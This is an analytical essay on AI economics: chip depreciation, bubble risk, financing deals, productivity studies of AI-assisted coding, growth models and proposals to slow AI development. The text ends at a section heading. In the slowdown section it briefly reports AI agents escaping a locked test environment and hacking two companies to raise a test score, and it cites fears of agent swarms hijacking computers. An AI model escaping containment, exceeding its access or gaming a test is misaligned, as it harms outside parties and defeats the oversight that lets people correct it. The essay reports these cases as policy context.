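Chips may also lose their value sooner than company accounts assume. If a company's chip spending grows 70% a year and it spreads the cost of each purchase over six years, the cost it records each year is 39% of that year's spending. If better chips made the old ones worthless after three years, that figure would be 64%, and reported profits would fall sharply. So far, the chip shortage has kept even Nvidia's H100 from 2022 expensive to rent, but old chips could lose their value quickly once the shortage ends.

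Competition could remove profits even if use keeps growing. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, this week. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the lower prices reduced its potential growth by about a tenth. The six leading Chinese AI companies, which give away many of their models, earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But their free models can push down the leaders' prices, because customers who could switch can demand a discount. 80,000 Hours expects this pressure to grow if the best models stop improving and open ones catch up.

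Critics also object to circular financing, in which suppliers help to fund the customers who buy from them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors and buys the chips.
2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
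3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom protects, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't protect. Part of the difference is because the unprotected investors are repaid last. Google similarly backs the rent on data centres for Anthropic, for which developers borrowed another $15.2 billion.

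Outside investors provide the money in these deals, so suppliers aren't simply paying themselves, but suppliers still bear some of the risk. Anthropic would be most likely to default after demand for AI collapsed, when used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. Trouble at one company can also spread quickly to others. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12% on December 4 after the news of OpenAI's flat revenue.

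Epoch AI is more optimistic, and concludes from the same deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan when it had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, and lenders provided nearly all of the money, much of it before revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI's conclusion was fair in August, but lenders have since become more selective. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation, while Anthropic's shares trade 45% above the price at which it sold them in November.

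The best reply to the bubble argument is that AI companies can't get enough compute to serve their customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough capacity to meet demand. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blames mainly on computing power bought at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of that power at $5 billion. Spare capacity would have been cheap if the industry had already built too much.

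A shortage shows that customers want AI at today's prices, but those prices may be too low to last. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, more than its revenue. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, which is better evidence that customers will pay what AI costs. The shortage is also weak evidence that demand in 2029 will be high enough to fill the data centres that companies are ordering now.

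### What railways and telecoms left behind

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that later changes the economy. During Britain's Railway Mania, from 1844 to 1847, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies built only about two-thirds of the authorised lines, but the network still grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. Passenger journeys more than doubled in the decade after the crash.

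Telecommunications companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. By one estimate, less than 5% of it was in use after the crash. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002, and investors later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was then the largest in American history. Yet the number of internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005, and new internet companies benefited from the cheap capacity.

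An AI crash could likewise ruin investors without reducing use. New owners could buy data centres cheaply and, with less debt to repay, charge less. But it would probably leave less of lasting value than earlier crashes did, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while railway lines and glass fibre stay useful for decades. Buildings and power connections would last longer than chips, but servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning and running a large AI data centre.

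A crash would also damage frontier progress more than adoption. Developers need continual investment to train better models, but people could keep using existing ones, just as railways kept carrying passengers after investors stopped paying for new lines. You and Bye expect that if revenue passes $300 billion in 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopt it. That would be less than 1% of the world's output.

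## Productivity and economic growth

A trillion-dollar AI industry would make up less than 1% of the world's output, so AI can become central to the economy only through what everyone else produces with it. Economists measure this as productivity, which in its simplest form is output per hour of work. By late 2026, AI had greatly increased the amount of code programmers wrote but had increased the amount of finished software much less, and its effect on overall American productivity was barely visible.

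### More code, slightly more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

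AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically firm. However, these methods tend to miss gains that build up with practice. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. That pattern is hard to interpret because productive developers may use AI more.

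The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra work didn't come just from developers splitting their changes into smaller pieces. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of pull requests, either. But nobody measured what the added code was worth. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

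In larger samples, AI tools increase coding much more than they increase software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. IT Brew reports an even larger gap for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

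Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, because somebody has to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, developers would use only about 2.5% more AI for each hour of human work. At such a low elasticity, AI mostly complements human work and can't easily replace it.

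A standard formula shows what this implies. Let x be the amount of coding and z the amount of all other work on a release, both set to 1 before AI:

releases = (a × x^(−3) + (1 − a) × z^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, a has to be 0.57. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33%, barely more than the 30% developers have already gained. If coding stayed at 2.8 times its original level and the other work rose by 30%, releases would rise by 65%. This is only an illustration, because the estimate of 0.25 compares AI with people rather than coding with everything else. But it suggests that better coding models alone would do little for these developers, and that AI that helps with testing, design and review would do much more.

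The software company had already started to automate review. Its developers produced about three times as many pull requests in total, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial, with fewer written comments. The company didn't reverse more changes afterwards, so it may have removed a bottleneck without doing much harm, but it may also have stopped looking for problems that take longer to appear.

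### Why the gains shrink

Even a large gain in one industry has a small effect on the economy. Suppose software development accounts for 2% of a country's output and AI lets it produce 30% more. Total output rises by 0.6%. If that takes three years, annual growth is 0.2 percentage points higher during that time, and then the boost ends unless AI improves productivity again.

This also assumes that people want the extra software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. The new apps either took users from existing ones or attracted hardly any. A developer who uses AI to win customers from a competitor gains, but the economy gains only to the extent that the new app is better or cheaper.

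Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard who advised President Obama, described three groups of firms in a July interview with Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little so far, so their measured productivity has fallen. Most haven't started using it seriously. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If that 10% became 20% more productive, another 20% became 5% less productive and the rest stayed the same, productivity across the economy would rise by only 1%.

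Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. It gives reason to expect AI's effect to grow even if the models stop improving, because firms in the first group should eventually recover their investment. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, since a firm that will never benefit looks the same at the start as one that will.

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. American labour productivity has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. Furman thinks AI may have contributed around half a percentage point of that total. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also conclude that the effect has been small and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

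Better technology may not explain all of the pickup. Output per hour also rises when firms give workers more equipment or work them harder, so economists calculate total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version that also removes changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5%. These figures rule out the claim that AI has already caused a productivity boom, but they are noisy and often revised, so they can't rule out a contribution as small as the one Furman suggests.

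AI has affected the economy more through spending than through productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the rush to build data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, American companies were spending 1.3% of GDP more on data centres and their equipment than the earlier trend implied. They imported about three-quarters of this, including most of the chips. Imports don't count towards American GDP, so the construction boom raised it by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer, so they spent more, which brought the total increase to about 0.6%.

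Spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone later uses them, so even that 0.6% isn't evidence that AI is useful. Furman calculates that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

### The case for slow diffusion

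In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution in a July 2026 keynote. They claim that a more capable model changes little until it has passed through four stages.

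1. Researchers invent a method that makes AI more capable.
2. Companies turn it into a product that people can rely on.
3. Early users learn what the product is good for and how to work with it.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can add a model to its software in an afternoon, but a hospital may need new training, new liability rules and a new division of work between doctors and nurses before it benefits. Better models don't remove these limits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by the same authors, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although modern equipment exists and the drawbacks of doing without it are obvious.

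The history of steam power supports their timetable. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam noticeably raised British productivity only after 1830, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts described in an IMF article (2025). At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Manufacturers also had to bring workers together in factories before they could use the engines properly.

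Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity. Factory owners in the 1890s often replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work instead of the shafts. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half two decades later, just as productivity began to surge.

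Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, adds the example of self-driving cars. Google started its project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Driving badly can kill people, so the developers had to make a working prototype extremely reliable before they could sell rides. Mistakes are less serious in most office work, so self-driving cars are a better precedent for medicine or aviation than for writing marketing copy.

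### Do the bottlenecks hold?

The theory that AI will diffuse slowly is hard to test. It predicts that capabilities will improve quickly while their effects remain modest, so neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one counts against it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the argument as almost a tautology, though it makes one short-term prediction, that the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025. A better test is whether firms with the best access to AI still take years to benefit.

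By that test, the software company's results are mixed. Even with unlimited budgets, the developers took ten months to double their output, and their gains grew with practice. Developers who used AI gained no more than colleagues who didn't after any of three major model releases, which fits the idea that learning matters more than capability. These estimates are imprecise, because few developers were still working without AI. But ten months is much shorter than the decades that factories took to adopt electricity, and the company automated most of its review within months of the target.

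Software doesn't need new buildings, and AI reaches people through devices they already own. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, discussed why AI could spread extremely fast. A developer can add a feature to ChatGPT and tell hundreds of millions of users about it the next day, and AI can help users fit it into their work. This is a good argument that the third stage could happen quickly. It applies less to the fourth, because telling users about a feature doesn't change a hospital's liability rules.

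Ordinary users may also adopt AI without changing much. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, describes people as adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That is plausible for individuals, but electricity also seemed unremarkable in most homes long after it had transformed factories.

Critics reply that the bottlenecks are largely human work, which AI could also take over. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. Like Forethought, theahura thinks developers could teach AI the skills it lacks by recording people at work, and has not yet heard why any particular ability should remain beyond it.

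This objection raises the right question for the very long run, but it doesn't settle how long the transition takes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years because researchers have to observe the effects on patients. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery shortens the whole process by only a third. The paper recommends that governments ask how trials could be faster, for instance by replacing some with simulations, instead of treating the delay as fixed.

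In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concedes that the framework holds only if there is no break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor's group tests whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers have so far rejected the agents' papers. The group still expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, so its disagreement with people who forecast rapid change is now mostly about what happens outside the laboratory.

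### When AI does half of a job

Growth models formalize the argument that bottlenecks limit the gains from automation. Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours on each client, ten preparing figures and ten discussing them with the client. If AI prepares the figures instantly, the discussion still takes ten hours, so the accountant can serve at most twice as many clients.

The same limit applies to an economy if people have to do the remaining tasks and can move into them from the work AI takes over. When AI does a share s of the work, output rises to 1 / (1 − s) times its earlier level, the same formula as for AI research. The table converts this to extra growth per year, which depends on how long the change takes.

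| Share of all work that AI does | Output compared with before | Extra growth if it takes 10 years | Extra growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1% a year | 0.4% a year |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 3.6% a year | 1.2% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% a year | 8% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% a year | 17% a year |

Doubling output in ten years would be a very large change for any rich country. But once AI had taken over half of all work, growth would return to normal unless AI went on to take over more. Explosive growth, which most researchers in this debate define as 30% a year or more, requires AI to take over nearly all work quickly. The table overstates AI's effect because it assumes that AI costs nothing and that displaced workers find other jobs at once.

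Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, after the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, finds that most of the productivity gains from past automation in America came from giving tasks to machines, which improve quickly, instead of people, who improve slowly. In the paper's model, automation keeps spreading through both production and research, and growth accelerates slowly over the next 75 years. By 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19% higher.

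Agriculture shows why enormous progress on one task can have little effect on overall economic growth. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, because machines, fertiliser and better seeds let a few people grow food for everyone. Food became cheap, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and work that was hard to make more productive, such as nursing and teaching, became a larger share of the economy. If AI makes software and legal documents nearly free, they too will become a small part of the economy, and further improvements in producing them will add little to growth.

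### The low estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated a much smaller effect over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks × cost saving

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI cuts labour costs by about 27% on the tasks it helps with. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total cost of those tasks falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of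 about 0.66% over the decade.

The formula is sound for small changes, but the numbers in it are old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to build a system for each use, whereas one language model can do thousands of tasks. The 27% came from models that couldn't work as agents. If firms instead used AI for all of the 20% and halved the labour cost of that work, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.535, or 5.3% over ten years. That is eight times as much, but still only half a percentage point a year.

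The effect would be much larger only if AI did tasks outside that 20%, created valuable new kinds of work or sped up science. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out most of these possibilities, so it is a reasonable estimate of what AI office assistants like those of 2023 could do for the economy, but a poor guide to a decade in which agents keep getting better.

### How growth could become explosive

The argument for explosive growth begins with a limit on ordinary investment. A company that buys more machines without hiring more people gets less and less from each one. In a common model, output depends on capital K (buildings and machines), labour L and technology A:

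output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If capital has an exponent of 1/3 in the production function, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Investment cannot double the number of workers today, but an economy whose AI and robots can do every job can manufacture more workers. Extra machines would no longer stand idle for lack of people to operate them, and output could grow as fast as factories could build machines and the robots to run them.

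How fast the number of robots can grow depends mainly on what each one costs. Suppose a robot does work worth $50,000 a year, its owner spends half of that on more robots, and 10% of robots wear out every year. The number of robots then grows 15% a year if each costs $100,000, 30% at about $62,000, and 40% at $50,000. This calculation ignores raw materials, energy and factory space, and it assumes that the work keeps its value as robots become common. Still, it shows that machines could produce explosive growth without superhuman intelligence if they could replace people and earn back their cost in little more than a year.

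In the 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman said that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 to $1 million and works less well than a person. The argument therefore depends on large improvements in robots as well as in AI. They suggested that a start could be made without better robots by having AI watch through a phone camera and tell an untrained person how to do skilled manual work.

Research adds a second source of acceleration. AI that does science would improve technology, and better technology raises the output of every machine and worker. Doubling capital, labour and research together therefore more than doubles output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that fully automated production makes growth speed up as technology improves, and that automating research as well could, in theory, make output infinite within a finite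 time. It also shows that if even a small set of essential tasks still needs people, those tasks limit total output, and growth can stay at ordinary rates even when machines do almost all the work.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth in 2023, when both worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI. They considered many possible obstacles, including regulation, scarce energy and tasks that people want other people to do. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

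Epoch AI later built these ideas into a model called GATE. It works as a loop:

1. Investors pay for computing power and better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks.
3. AI workers, running on the same chips, raise output.
4. Investors put part of the extra output into more computing power.

Sevilla and Edelman criticised their own organisation's model for assuming that investors look far ahead and invest enormous sums as soon as the expected return justifies it. Edelman expects investors to proceed in steps, risking perhaps ten times what AI currently earns, with each step taking longer to build than the last. The same loop would then produce a more gradual acceleration.

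### What separates the models

| Estimate | Work that AI does | What holds growth back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 5% of tasks within ten years | Few tasks and modest savings | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | A slowly rising share | Tasks that people still do | Output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% by 2060 |
| Sevilla and Edelman | All purely mental work by about 2035 | Too few robots | Growth of about 10% a year |
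| Erdil and Besiroglu | Eventually nearly everything | Energy, regulation and other obstacles | Explosive growth is plausible |

The economists and the AI forecasters mostly agree on the mathematics. Charles Jones helped write both the paper in which full automation leads to infinite output and the one in which weak links keep growth slow. The models differ in how soon AI will do the last tasks. That date matters greatly because output is proportional to 1 / (1 − s), where s is the share of work AI does. Raising that share from 98% to 99% doubles output, while raising it from 1% to 2% increases output by about 1%.

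The models also differ in how easily people can do without the tasks that remain. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 suggests that AI and people are poor substitutes today, which supports the cautious models. But it describes how developers worked over a few years in organisations designed for people. Factory owners who had just installed electric motors would also have struggled to run their old machines in a new way. Over decades, firms can redesign their products and procedures around whatever is cheap, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

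Evidence from factories and laboratories would be more useful for predicting AI's effect on economic growth than another coding benchmark, because programmers work entirely on computers and can test their results easily. Fast progress on robots would weaken the case that physical work will remain a bottleneck. If AI designed better experiments but they took just as long to run, research would also be a bottleneck.

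### From 2.5% to 10% a year

In the Yicai interview, Furman forecast that American labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He contrasted this with the 10% annual growth that some people in Silicon Valley expect. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that there had been no AI miracle, and calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

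An extra percentage point of annual productivity growth compounds over time. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5% a year and in 28 years at 2.5%. By 2040, workers would produce about 15% more per hour at 2.5% than at 1.5%. That gain is almost four times the one in Jones and Tonetti's model, so Furman is optimistic by the standards of people who take weak links seriously.

Sevilla and Edelman suggested that annual economic growth could rise from 2% to 4% by the end of the decade and reach 10% around 2035, when AI might be able to do all mental work as cheaply as a person. Their forecast is tentative, and one of them gave a 90% range of 2027 to 2045 or 2050 for when AI would reach that level.

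| Yearly growth | Output doubles in |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 4% | 18 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |

Their argument for 4% growth looks doubtful. They reasoned that AI companies earning several hundred billion dollars a year would double the growth rate. But two extra points of growth in the United States mean adding about $670 billion of extra output every year, on top of the previous year's increase. AI revenue would have to keep rising by that much annually, or users would have to gain far more than they pay. Users might well gain that much, since prices are falling so quickly, but the productivity figures for 2026 don't show it yet.

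The 10% figure is easier to defend, although growth at that rate probably wouldn't last. Sevilla and Edelman estimate that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely. If AI took over all of these tasks and people moved to other work, output would rise by 43%. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, that gain would bring growth to 9.5% a year if spread over five years, or 5.7% if spread over ten. Growth would then slow unless robots or faster research sustained it, so they consider robots, the returns to more scientific labour and the returns to higher intelligence the main uncertainties after 2035.

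Their forecasts of capability have proved too cautious. In 2025 they thought it likely that AI would basically solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, and it had solved several by late 2026. If capability alone determined growth, the economy should also be ahead of their schedule. In late 2026 there was no sign of that, as the slow-diffusion view predicts, though they hadn't forecast a large effect this early.

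### Central without an explosion

AI could become central to society without unusual economic growth. American households and businesses spend less than 2% of GDP on electricity, but hospitals, banks and water systems can't operate without it. A technology's share of output, and even its effect on growth, can be a poor measure of how much people depend on it.

AI may create dependence faster than it creates output. By April 2026, one software company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI, and AI was also reviewing most of them, but it had increased each developer's output by perhaps 46%. If the tools stopped working, output might fall well below its level before AI, because the company now has far more code than its engineers have read. There is also evidence that people who rely on AI for a long time can lose some of the skills they need to check it. Such dependence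 isn't necessarily bad, since few people could manage without supermarkets, but it gives the companies that run AI a great deal of influence.

Work could change a great deal while total employment stays about the same. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the overall labour market. Mihov points to radiologists, whom many expected AI to replace. Hospitals want more of them, because a doctor with AI can read many more scans. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will spend more and more of their time directing and checking AI.

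Edelman described a scenario in which AI guides people through work they don't understand, so that an untrained person could do what used to require years of experience. Employers would still hire people, but skilled workers would face many more competitors and their pay could fall. Measured output would rise, but this could be the largest economic change in the lives of people who had spent years acquiring those skills.

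AI already produces scientific results that matter to researchers regardless of their effect on GDP. Carollo and colleagues list OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Faster research could eventually raise growth, but some of its benefits would never show up in GDP. A vaccine that prevents a disease may even reduce GDP at first, because people no longer pay for treatment. Sevilla and Edelman think AI could add years to human life without causing explosive growth.

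Government is harder to automate than its paperwork. A benefits office could use AI to read applications, draft decisions and find errors, and citizens might deal with AI more often than with officials. But someone would still have to choose between competing aims, hear appeals and answer for mistakes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AI as capable as people would not give us a bureaucracy without humans. An office could therefore rely on AI for nearly every case and still need officials with the authority and knowledge to overrule it.

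## Slowing AI down on purpose

Most forecasts of continued growth assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down on a large scale. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, but people who extend trend lines usually don't. Governments didn't cap training runs during the years the trend data cover, so the data can't show what a cap would do.

The assumption is weakest for forecasts of very fast progress, because rapid progress gives people a reason to intervene. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training.

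### Where a brake can act

| What the brake acts on | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training and AI research | A wait before a new model may help build the next | Sales, use of older models, construction of data centres |
| Chips | Export licences | Better algorithms, and work on chips already sold |
| Sites and power | A local ban on data centres | Building elsewhere, and better chips at existing sites |
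| Release of models | Tests that a model must pass before sale | Use inside the company that made it |
| Use in particular sectors | Clinical trials, liability for medical errors | Development, and use in other sectors |

Most countries already have binding rules for particular sectors, but these mainly reduce how much people use AI and what its developers earn. Limits on releasing models also leave a large gap, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies kept using those models without releasing them, AI would seem to slow down while their internal research continued.

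### From an open letter to a White House accord

The year's first large call for a way to slow AI down came from the industry's own employees. On July 28, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than a slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter, which did not commit anyone to act (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

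In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

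His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

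On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business) signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor might find a reason to delay a model, but none of these deadlines limits computing power, so they have almost no direct effect on growth. President Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs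 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and from training it or using it internally. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

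On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. None of this is law, and VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement.

### What a 90-day delay would do

A one-off delay moves a growth curve to a later date but leaves it as steep as before. A delay that recurs with every generation makes it less steep. Suppose that a developer produces one generation of models a year, that each has 12 times the effective compute of the last, and that the developer then has to stand still for d days:

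yearly growth = 12^(365 / (365 + d))

The last column applies the same delay to the length of task that AI can do, starting from a doubling time of four months.

| Delay per generation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of task length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 times | 4 months |
| 14 days | 11 times | 4.2 months |
| 60 days | 8.4 times | 4.7 months |
| 90 days | 7.3 times | 5 months |
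| 180 days | 5.3 times | 6 months |
| 365 days | 3.5 times | 8 months |

A 90-day delay cuts growth from 12-fold to 7.3-fold a year. After five years, the developer is about one generation behind where it would have been. Growth of 7.3-fold a year is still very fast, so such a slowdown would postpone the continued-growth scenario rather than replace it with the fading one.

The calculation could understate or overstate the slowdown. Developers release more than one model a year, and with three equal generations a year, each followed by a 90-day pause, growth would fall to about fourfold. But progress wouldn't really stop during the pauses, because factories would keep delivering chips, so the next training run could be larger.

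Amodei's proposal is also narrower, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the extra 0.7 doubles every five months, models three months older provide 66% of it (2^(−3/5)), and the pace drops from 1.7 to 1.46, or by about 14%.

The AI Futures Project has simulated the proposal in more detail. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

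| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. They can both be right, because six weeks could lose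 Anthropic much of its lead over competitors, but its researchers kept working in the meantime and the delay happens only once.

### Rules that already bind
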